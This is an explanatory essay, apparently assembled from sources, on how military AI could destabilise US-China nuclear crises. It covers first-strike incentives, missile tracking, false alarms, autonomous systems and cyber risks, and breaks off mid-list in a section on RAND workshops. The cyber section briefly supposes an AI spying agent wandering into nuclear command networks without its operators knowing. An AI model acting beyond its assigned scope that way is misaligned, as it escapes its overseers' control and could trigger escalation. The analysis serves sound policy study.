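# American and Chinese warnings that military AI could destabilise crises

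## What is crisis stability, and who is warning about it?

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first, either to gain an advantage or to pre-empt an attack it fears. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when they feared a surprise attack with nuclear bombers and missiles. Since about 2017, members of the strategic communities in the United States and China have warned that military artificial intelligence (AI) could undermine crisis stability. A confrontation between the two countries, for instance over Taiwan, might then become a war that neither government wanted. These communities consist of the officers, officials, think-tank analysts and scholars who write about their country's defence and advise on it. They take most of their vocabulary from the Cold War, but they do not all use it in the same way.

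### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, made the central argument in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the book's later edition (Schelling, 1980), the argument begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects the same of him, so each has a reason to fire first.

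The worry was topical. By October 1957 the commander of America's nuclear bombers was keeping up to a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes, so that they could escape an attack on their bases. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) recounts that this meant they would also take off on false alarms. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited press reports that American crews had taken off because radar operators had mistaken birds and meteorites for an attack. That same month the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons.

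An example with invented numbers shows how this fear can lead a leader to attack. Suppose that peace brings the leader a loss of 0, striking first a loss of 60 (from retaliation and the war that follows) and being struck first a loss of 100. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, while striking has a loss of 60 whatever the rival had planned. The leader therefore gains by striking only if *p* is more than 60%. In a footnote, Schelling puts the same test as a ratio between the loss from wrongly attacking and the loss from wrongly waiting. Here those losses are 60 and 40 (100 minus 60), and odds of 60 to 40 are equivalent to a probability of 60%.

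Now suppose a new technology makes a first strike more effective, so that less retaliation follows and the side striking first loses only 30. The threshold falls to 30%. A leader who put the chance of attack at 45% would have waited before but would strike now, even though the leader's aims and information are unchanged. The rival can do the same sum, so it has reason to raise its own estimate of being attacked. The threshold also falls to 30% if striking first still means losing 60 but being struck first means losing 200. It rises to 90% if enough of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike to make the attacker lose 90.

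Schelling's own model gave a less alarming result than his burglar example, because fear did not build up gradually between two calculating players who knew the odds. He assigned each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. With these values, a player does better to attack only if the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If both players have a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, both still choose restraint, and fear adds nothing to the original 20%. If one of them has an 80% chance, both attack at once.

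He got the gradual spiral by adding an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will set its system to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms, which could set off its own attack. Its rival sees the danger grow and does the same. Both would be safer with less sensitive settings, but an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce because the settings are largely criteria for future decisions, such as how long to wait to be sure. AI warning software would pose the same difficulty, since a rival cannot inspect its code.

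Wilson, a historian of science, offers a caution about the word "stability". Schelling, who had trained in modelling national economies, took the mathematics of stable systems from that work. Other strategists, chiefly Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, then applied the term to proposals they had drawn up years earlier for basing bombers and missiles. Someone who calls a weapon "destabilising" may therefore be reporting a finding, or may be using the word to make a policy they already preferred sound respectable. This applies equally to Chinese criticism of American missile defence and American criticism of China's nuclear build-up.

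### Crisis, arms-race and strategic stability

Crisis stability is one part of strategic stability, a broader idea that specialists have never agreed how to define. Edward Warner, who represented the American defence secretary at the New START arms-control talks with Russia, distinguished three broad uses of the term "strategic stability". James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes them in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection from the US Army War College. Some writers mean only that nuclear rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Others mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and a few mean peaceful relations in general.

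The narrow sense of strategic stability is the most useful for judging claims about AI, because it can be tested against particular weapons and plans. It means that nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first (crisis stability) or to race for new arms (arms-race stability). Acton calls an arms race unstable when states add or improve nuclear weapons because they fear an opponent would gain by using its own first in a crisis. He also warns against reducing crisis stability to the accuracy of missiles and the hardness of silos. Cold War analysts could quantify those, but their models could not capture emotion, bad advice and misperception. He thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike.

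Chinese writers are similarly divided. Li Bin, a physicist and arms-control scholar, describes two schools in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. The larger school, influential among scholars of international relations and diplomats, treats strategic stability as the overall steadiness of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. A smaller group of technical and military experts, including Li, uses the narrow sense. An American might therefore suspect evasion when a Chinese delegation puts general political topics on the agenda of a nuclear dialogue, but the delegation may simply be using the broader definition.

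Crisis stability and arms-race stability can also conflict. Li argues that the growth of China's arsenal mostly supports stability, because it makes Chinese retaliation more certain, and that Americans object because they are used to superiority. More survivable Chinese missiles may make a first strike less tempting in a crisis, but they may also prompt Washington to build more weapons or better defences. Li sees a contradiction in the United States seeking talks on strategic stability while building defences meant to blunt Chinese retaliation. The American historian Francis Gavin finds a related tension in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*: the United States pursued nuclear stability and nuclear coercion at the same time.

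Even experts in regular contact use different wording. Brookings (2024) published a glossary by the American members of its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, and the Chinese members wrote their own. The American glossary defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) applies the term only to incentives to use nuclear weapons.

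### Second strikes, launch orders and entanglement

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive an attack and still retaliate, which discourages enemies from striking first. In the 1950s American analysts noticed that a large force of bombers on a few exposed bases might not deter an attack, since an enemy could destroy it on the ground. The United States responded by putting missiles in hardened, dispersed silos and on submarines. According to Schelling's foreword to Colby and Gerson, the defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets protect their forces too, because they would be less likely to consider an attack if they did not fear one.

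For a long time China had very few long-range missiles and, as Li explains in the Brookings essay, protected them partly by keeping their number secret, so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. As American detection improved, China turned to submarines and mobile missile launchers. Chinese experts therefore pay close attention to anything that helps the United States find those launchers or shoot down the few missiles that would survive a first strike. The United States would need fewer interceptors if fewer missiles survived.

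Weapons that survive an attack are of little use without launch orders. The satellites, radars, radio links, command posts and aircraft that warn of attack and carry those orders are known as nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Many of them also serve conventional forces. Specialists use the term "entanglement" when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or launchers. Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) makes the best-known case that this is dangerous.

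The danger runs as follows. In a conventional war over Taiwan, say, American forces might strike a Chinese radar or communications site to protect their ships and aircraft. If the same site also serves China's nuclear forces, leaders in Beijing would see part of their warning system go dark and could not be sure whether a nuclear attack was next. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an incidental attack, and notes that Chinese strikes on American satellites could have the same effect in Washington. He lists four reasons why the risk is growing:

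- Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber and anti-satellite weapons, are better able to reach such systems.
- The American nuclear command system, and probably the Chinese and Russian ones, rely more on equipment with two uses.
- Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer back-ups.
- All three militaries plan to attack an opponent's command networks in a conventional war.

The risk would be even greater if China planned to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, because its leaders might then fear losing their weapons unless they used them. Acton thought in 2019 that China was considering this change.

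Americans conducted this debate almost alone until the Carnegie Endowment asked Chinese and Russian scholars to examine the problem. Tong Zhao and Li Bin call the risks "underappreciated" in their chapter of the resulting report, *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017). Chinese concern is now easier to find. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that China's strategic community worries about "cross-domain entanglement", a broader term that includes space, cyberspace and AI.

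Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the argument. They argue that "use it or lose it" is false logic, and that states have often used dual-capable systems in war without setting off a nuclear exchange. That history is reassuring about the weapons themselves, but less so about attacks on warning and command networks, because few if any past wars involved one nuclear power systematically blinding another.

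### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a line that at least one participant considers important. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, distinguishes three ways this happens.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts intentionally but does not know that it is crossing a line its opponent has drawn. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but the signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed them. Accidental escalation begins with something that no leader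 intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities.

The remedies differ. Threats can deter a deliberate step, but they do not stop a state from crossing a line it does not know about. Preventing that requires the other side to explain where the line is, which governments are often reluctant to do because it may reveal a weakness. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear orders. The remedies can also conflict, because forces held at high readiness to deter an attack are more exposed to accidents.

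Some cases fall between the types. A government that retaliates because of a false report has acted on purpose, yet the RAND study treats this as close to an accident. The same would apply to a commander who acted on an AI system's mistake. The American members of the Brookings dialogue use a single category, unintentional escalation, for both inadvertent and accidental cases. The doctrine of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), starts instead from the idea of war control, which holds that commanders can plan and limit escalation.

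*Wars Are Not Accidents*, an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without leaders' authorisation. This argument mainly counters fears of a purely accidental war. It applies less well to the Korean War, in which leaders on both sides authorised their moves but Washington still ended up in a war with China that it had not expected.

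### What counts as military AI

The American glossary from the Brookings dialogue uses the Pentagon's definition of AI, which is machines that perform tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. Military uses vary widely. Image-analysis software searches satellite and drone pictures for vehicles or missile launchers. Decision-support systems analyse information and recommend actions to a human commander. Autonomous aircraft, boats and submarines move, and in some cases select and attack targets, without further intervention by an operator. Cyber tools find and exploit flaws in an opponent's networks, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise intelligence and draft plans.

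Few of these systems are directly involved in launching nuclear weapons. They matter to crisis stability because they could change the quantities in the calculation above: how much a country would lose by striking first, how much it would lose if struck, and how likely its leader thinks an attack is. They could also make a crisis more stable. Trinkunas and Lin point out that good analysis software might help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis.

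The PLA calls building its forces around AI "intelligentisation" (智能化). In Chinese military writing, it follows mechanisation, the age of tanks and aircraft, and informatisation, the age of digital networks. Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for faster progress towards it in his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2017. The Pentagon has no equally established term, but it is buying the same kinds of system.

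### The two communities

The bodies below produce much of the published discussion. They range from parts of the armed forces to private institutes.

| Body | What it is | Tie to its government |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| RAND | Nonprofit research institute | Does much of its defence research under Pentagon contracts |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Washington think tank | Private; donors include companies and government agencies; staff move in and out of office |
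| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Research centre at Georgetown University | Private; began with foundation money; former officials on its staff |
| Brookings Institution | Washington think tank | Private; many former officials |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Washington think tank | Private; donors include governments and arms companies |
| Pentagon | Defence ministry | Sets military policy and reports to Congress on the PLA |
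| Congressional commissions | Expert panels, such as the National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | Congress creates and funds them; their advice does not bind |
| **China** | | |
| Academy of Military Sciences | The PLA's leading institute for doctrine | Part of the PLA, under the Central Military Commission |
| National University of Defense Technology | The PLA's main science and engineering university | Part of the PLA, under the same commission |
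| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University | University think tank in Beijing | State university; a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, helped to found it |
| Fudan University | Shanghai university with researchers on AI and security | State university under the education ministry |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Foreign-policy think tank | Attached to the Shanghai city government |
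| Foreign Ministry's arms control department | Diplomats | Prepares and presents China's official positions |

The US government can influence the work of private American institutes. In early 2015, RAND finished a report on aggression short of war, which the Pentagon held in security review from that April until April 2016 (RAND, 2016). US Army Pacific, the army command that would fight in a war with China, sponsored a later RAND project called "Managing Escalation for Strategic Advantage", and its interest went beyond avoiding escalation. RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect its clients' views.

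Every Chinese body in the table belongs to the state, though a university professor is further from the chain of command than an officer at the Academy of Military Sciences. Military units also supply people for talks that are nominally academic. Li names the PLA's Equipment Development Department and its subordinate units as important sources of expertise for dialogues on strategic stability. The United States sanctioned that department in September 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and Li regards the sanctions, which included visa bans, as a serious obstacle to such talks. Brookings and CISS have nevertheless brought American and Chinese experts together since 2019 to discuss military AI in a Track II dialogue. Such talks are unofficial, but their results often reach both governments.

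## How could military AI turn a crisis into a war?

Analysts have described seven main ways in which military AI could start or widen a war between nuclear-armed states. Each has a counter-argument, and there is little direct evidence either way. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear operations. Analysts therefore rely mostly on reasoning about causes, along with experience of older automated systems.

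### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines can survive a first strike only if the attacker does not know where they are. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors could reveal their locations, but they collect far more data than human analysts can examine. Image-recognition software could search the data for launchers, match sightings from different sensors and follow each vehicle as it moves. A country that could do this for nearly all of a rival's launchers might hope to destroy them before they fired. The rival would then have a reason to use its missiles early in a crisis, while it still had them. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) is named after the end point of this process, at which no state could be sure of retaliating after a nuclear first strike.

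Radar satellites that can track mobile launchers are getting cheaper. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office estimate that 21 of them would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. One of these covers about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, but hundreds or thousands could keep a near-constant watch. Radar works at night and through cloud, whereas satellite cameras get a usable view of land only about 30% of the time.

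Modest improvements in tracking can greatly reduce the number of missile launchers that survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 0.7 probability of finding and destroying each launcher. On average, 30 launchers survive. If better software raises the probability by about a third, to 0.95, only 5 survive on average, which shrinks the force left to retaliate by five-sixths.

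Missile defence widens the gap. Suppose the attacker also has 20 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of stopping a missile. Against 30 missiles, they would stop about 10 and let 20 through. Against 5 missiles, the attacker could fire four interceptors at each and have a 72% chance of stopping them all.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies a similar calculation to real forces. It models an American strike in the 2030s, assuming that American surveillance keeps improving. In the model, even an enlarged Chinese mobile force that is already on high alert is left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. Advocates of stronger American missile defences want future systems to stop attacks of about that size.

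But a probability like 0.95 is very hard to reach. The attacker has to find the launcher, keep track of it, get a weapon to it before it moves and then destroy it. If each step works 90% of the time, the attack succeeds only 66% of the time, and software that made the first step perfect would raise that to just 73%. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, during which the launcher can move. The United States has chosen not to let its own missiles receive new target information in flight, because an enemy might interfere with it. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that, without such updates, an attacker would need up to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and several dozen for one that could use other roads or drive off them.

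Software can also misidentify targets. Trucks and buses far outnumber missile launchers, so software that mistook only 0.01% of them for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The country under surveillance can make identification harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Researchers have also shown that tiny changes to an image can make recognition software misclassify it, and that a change designed to fool one program often fools others.

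Submarines are harder still to find. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of Russia. Searching that area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in constant flight, even with a hypothetical sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away. A line of sensors across a narrow passage, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, is more practical. Such lines are a bigger problem for China, because its submarines are much noisier than American ones and have to pass through these straits to reach the open Pacific.

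Israel's June 2025 war with Iran gives some support to both sides. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 mobile missile launchers, and Iran's salvoes soon shrank. CSIS treats this as a warning to nuclear planners. But 120 launchers were only a third of Iran's force, and Israel had spent years preparing to attack a country that had no nuclear weapons.

Most technical work suggests that large arsenals will stay survivable for now. Glaser (2025), introducing a set of studies in *The end of MAD?*, concludes that American prospects for limiting damage by striking first are "poor and declining". AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* puts more emphasis on the dangers of a large lead in AI, but it also notes that an attacker would have to do many things at once, including destroying the submarines and preventing a launch on warning. A small surviving force may also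 deter more than its size suggests. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020), the source of the model CSIS used, found that China's ability to retaliate against the United States was far from assured in 2000 and 2010. Wu infers that China needed very little certainty of retaliating to consider its deterrent effective.

A government may respond to the fear of losing its second-strike forces long before any rival could destroy them. New submarines and missile fields take years to build, whereas a rival could improve its tracking software in weeks and keep the improvement secret. A rival that lacked the capability could not easily prove it, because looking at its satellites would not show how well the software behind them works. The government may also decide that wasting money on too many missiles is better than building too few and possibly losing its deterrent.

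Planners in both countries reason this way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged in 2025 that China's nuclear build-up was probably in part a response to advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The report made the case for mobile land-based missiles because AI and new sensors might make American submarines easier to find.

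Some of these reactions create new dangers. A country that sends its launchers into hiding early in a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack. Some reactions also make its forces depend more on early warning. CSIS calculates that none of China's missile silos would currently survive an accurate American nuclear strike, so China could use the missiles inside only by launching them before the American warheads landed. This gives China a strong incentive to adopt launch on warning, although CSIS counted just three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. Under that policy, a false alarm would be far more dangerous, and leaders would have only minutes to recognise it.

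### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it. In a war over Taiwan, the side that did this faster could destroy ships and air bases before the other side understood what was happening, so each military has a reason to automate more of its decisions. Its forces might then lose a battle, or cross a line that mattered to the opponent, before political leaders had met to discuss what to do. According to Horowitz, leaders who expect to lose that quickly may adopt launch on warning, or may authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Under time pressure, people also rely more on intuition and less on deliberation.

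Leaders had little time to make nuclear decisions even before AI. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that once radar had confirmed a Russian ballistic missile attack, an American president would have about 14 minutes to order the launch of the land-based missiles under threat. If Russia used hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly lower and so appear on radar later, the president would have about 2 minutes. Leaders have less time when the attacker is closer. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. China and the United States are much farther apart, but American bases in Asia are not far from China.

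Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If software took one minute to confirm a report that used to take analysts five, a president would have four more minutes to check it or telephone Beijing. A military could instead use those minutes to fire sooner, so the benefit depends as much on procedure as on technology. Some existing procedures already slow a launch. SIPRI notes that China typically stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime and may require a group of leaders to approve their use. A move to launch on warning would remove some of that protection.

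### False alarms and automation bias

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, and the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, there would be about one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about ten false alarms. Only about 9% of alarms would therefore be real.

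A leader who did this calculation and used the earlier 60% threshold for striking first would wait. But the result depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If a crisis has convinced the leader that the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system is about 91% likely to be true. Even a daily chance of about 1 in 660 would be enough for the alarm to push the leader past the 60% threshold. Anything that makes leaders more suspicious, including a rival's work on AI, therefore makes them more likely to believe a false alarm.

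AI adds its own sources of error. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train warning software largely on simulations, and it might fail in conditions the simulations left out. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force targeting program that failed in this way. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor tracking several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Operators often cannot see why such software reached its answer, so they may be unable to tell when it is overstating its accuracy.

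People also tend to trust an automated system's output over their own judgement or other evidence, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse than those without the aid, missing events that it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because operators trusted the system's identification of targets too much.

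The same bias could affect commanders who use decision-support systems, some of which also predict what an opponent will do. SIPRI considers predictions about intentions especially doubtful. Software can calculate where a missile will land but cannot reliably infer a government's resolve from the movements of its ships. But a commander may give both predictions the same weight if they appear on the same screen.

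Keeping a person in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction rather than an attack, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. An officer who had seen an AI system give correct answers for years might find it harder to overrule its warning.

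Better sensors and software can also reduce false alarms. In the example above, cutting false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% of days raises the chance that an alarm is true from 9% to about 50%. Requiring alarms from two independent systems, each with the original false-alarm rate, raises it to 99%. The United States already requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack before it would launch land-based missiles on warning. Much of the benefit of using two systems would disappear if a single program interpreted both sets of data, or if developers trained two programs on the same flawed simulations, because the errors would no longer be independent.

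Too little trust can also be dangerous, since leaders might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most common when a technology is new, followed by excessive distrust and then a more accurate view as users gain experience. This is less reassuring for nuclear warning than for most uses of AI, because operators can practise on simulations but will hardly ever experience a real warning.

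### When two sides' autonomous systems meet

Autonomous systems could also escalate a confrontation while working as their designers intended. Suppose two navies each program their patrol software to keep two more drones near a disputed reef than the other side has. Each rule looks defensive on its own. But if the first navy starts with 4 drones, the second sends 6, the first increases its number to 8, and so on. After 20 adjustments, one navy has 44 drones at the reef, although no commander ordered a build-up. Rules about when to jam a radar or return fire could interact in the same way, and much faster. Neither side could test for this properly beforehand, because it would have to guess how the other's secret software behaves.

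Financial markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones share index down almost 1,000 points within minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. In a military crisis, no comparable authority could impose a pause on both sides.

Militaries could still build limits into their own autonomous systems. A commander can confine drones to a certain area, cap their numbers or require human approval before they fire. Horowitz argues that militaries have strong reasons to do so, since they want full control over their weapons. Autonomous systems may also have an advantage over a frightened crew, because an owner with nobody aboard to protect can program them not to return fire. These limits might slow a force in battle, though, so each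 side may hesitate to adopt them without knowing that the other has.

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) lists uncrewed autonomous systems as one of five ways AI could raise the risk of war between the United States and China. The evidence for this danger is thin, because there is no publicly known case of autonomous forces from two nuclear-armed states escalating a clash by themselves.

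### Cyber operations that reach nuclear command systems

An intruder in a military network usually has to break in, explore and hide, whether the aim is to steal information or to disable something later. A defender who finds the intruder may therefore be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. AI makes this problem worse because it lets one side run many more intrusions at once and lets software choose its own route through a network. An AI agent sent to spy on a conventional command post might follow a connection into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems without its operators intending it or even noticing. The defender might then conclude that a disarming strike was close.

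There are precedents for reading an intrusion this way. In September 2007 Israel reportedly hacked Syria's air defences so that its aircraft could bomb a nuclear reactor. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. Fetter and Sankaran add that a government might disable one system, then claim during a crisis that it could disable the rest.

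The defender may not know who is responsible for a cyberattack. Su and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts, in a dialogue on cyber threats to nuclear command, considered whether a third party might stage an attack to provoke a conflict between the two countries. Tracing an intrusion can take weeks, and leaders who believed their launch orders might not get through would not want to wait that long.

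Cyber weapons are nevertheless a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. An attacker cannot properly test them on the target's real systems in peacetime, and they may work only once. Just before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces relied on, yet Ukraine went on fighting. Hackers have since attacked satellite systems more than 100 times in that war, though none of the attacks was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that cyber weapons are unlikely to tempt a state into a first strike, though a state that had already decided to strike might use them to improve its chances. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses and detect intruders. The greater danger is probably that a state could wrongly believe someone has compromised one of its nuclear systems and take drastic countermeasures.

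### Cheaper probing and less readable signals

Sending a crewed aircraft towards a rival's coast puts lives at risk. That risk limits how often governments do it and shows that they take the matter seriously. A drone costs less and puts no crew in danger, so governments can probe an opponent's defences more often, but each flight reveals less about their intentions. The opponent has to work out whether a drone is gathering information, testing its reactions, preparing the way for an attack or malfunctioning. More flights also mean more chances of a collision or a shoot-down.

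However, losing a drone may provoke a government less than losing a crew. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days in one of the worst crises between the two countries since the Cold War. In December 2016 a Chinese navy vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within a week. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. These cases suggest that uncrewed systems can make it easier for leaders to back down, though a government that expects such restraint may be more willing to shoot at drones.

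The lack of a crew matters much less when a drone attacks something valuable. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones against Russian strategic bombers and early-warning radars, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the air attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to the Ukrainian attacks with nuclear weapons, but similar attacks by a nuclear-armed opponent might have alarmed Moscow more.

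### Fielding systems too early

Both governments might prefer that neither used an AI system before testing it thoroughly. But neither can see how carefully the other tests, and each may fear that a delay of a year or two would leave it at a disadvantage. If both cut their testing short, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons, which makes the errors and unplanned interactions described above more likely. Su and colleagues note that fear of being left behind could also push states to automate parts of their nuclear forces.

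Horowitz doubts that militaries would behave so recklessly, since a system with serious safety flaws is not much use to them. The American armed forces already find AI hard to validate, which is a major obstacle to adopting it. Too much caution can also do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones, which probably hurt their army's performance. Likewise, an AI system that filtered out false alarms would do no good if nobody dared to use it.

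Horowitz sees the greatest danger in AI improving at a moderate pace, when a system is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious flaws. If AI improves slowly, militaries will not consider it ready, and if it improves quickly, it may become reliable before they depend on it. He also expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer chances. By that logic, North Korea and Pakistan would be more tempted by risky automation than the United States. China would fall in between for as long as its leaders doubted that enough of their missiles would survive a first strike.

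## What have American analysts warned, and how has their message changed?

American analysts began publishing detailed warnings about AI and crises with China in 2017. That July the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September Elsa Kania warned in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) that rapid progress could destabilise the military balance long before anyone built a superintelligence. Over the next nine years, analysts shifted their focus from weapons that choose their own targets to software that advises commanders, and from a mainly American-Russian nuclear contest to one that also includes China. Their advice changed less, and most major studies of the rivalry with China have recommended that Washington both compete harder and talk to Beijing. Analysts still disagree about what to do when these aims conflict.

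### Kania and the RAND workshops, 2017–2018

Two months after that first article, Kania (2017) set out her evidence at length in *Battlefield Singularity*, written for CNAS. She had read Chinese government plans, military and civilian journals, technical papers and press reports. PLA writers feared that a "generational gap" would open between their forces and America's, and they saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States rather than copy it. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for humans to follow. Kania called her analysis "somewhat speculative". As far as she could tell, the PLA had no formal strategy for AI, and its technical officers and commanders probably disagreed about it.

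Kania worried that if each military automated its weapons and command systems to act before the other, a clash could escalate without any commander choosing it. She thought the PLA might be readier than the Pentagon to take people out of decisions, partly because its leaders distrust their own personnel. But she also saw reasons to doubt this, since PLA authors stressed cooperation between people and machines, and senior Chinese commanders like to keep control themselves. She thought American forces might be at a disadvantage if their rivals adopted full autonomy and they did not, though she found it uncertain when, or whether, autonomy would bring a clear advantage.

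Public debate at the time centred on "killer robots", and senior Pentagon officials had promised that people would always make lethal decisions. Kania asked how much that promise meant if the person deciding relied on intelligence that software had already sorted. An error in that software, or enemy tampering, could mislead the officer supposedly in control. Decision-support systems later became one of the main American concerns.

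Kania's recommendations included both sides of the later dispute. She advised Washington to fund basic research, compete for foreign talent and consider restricting transfers of specialised AI chips. She also wanted the Pentagon to set up a working group on crisis stability, explore "circuit breakers" for AI systems and support unofficial talks with China. She did not think a ban on autonomous weapons was feasible, because great powers are unlikely to accept limits on capabilities they consider critical. She thought it more practical to start with outcomes they all want to avoid, such as inadvertent escalation.

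*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories, and officials from the Army, the defence secretary's office and the State Department.

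Russia dominated the examples. Geist and Lohn opened with Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia revealed in 2015 through an apparently staged leak on television. It was designed to carry a huge nuclear warhead to the American coast after an American first strike. Geist and Lohn thought that Russia, fearing American targeting and missile defences, probably meant it as a last-ditch second-strike weapon, but Western observers took it for a doomsday machine. China had a smaller part, gradually reaching nuclear parity with the United States and Russia in one of the four scenarios that participants considered.

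Participants agreed that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but they disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn described three camps:

- "Complacents", who tended to focus on technology more than strategy, thought the relevant tasks would remain too hard for AI. It would still struggle to tell real missile launchers from decoys, for instance.
- "Alarmists" thought AI would expose nuclear forces to attack, or would merely seem to, which might be enough to make a rival build more weapons or strike first.
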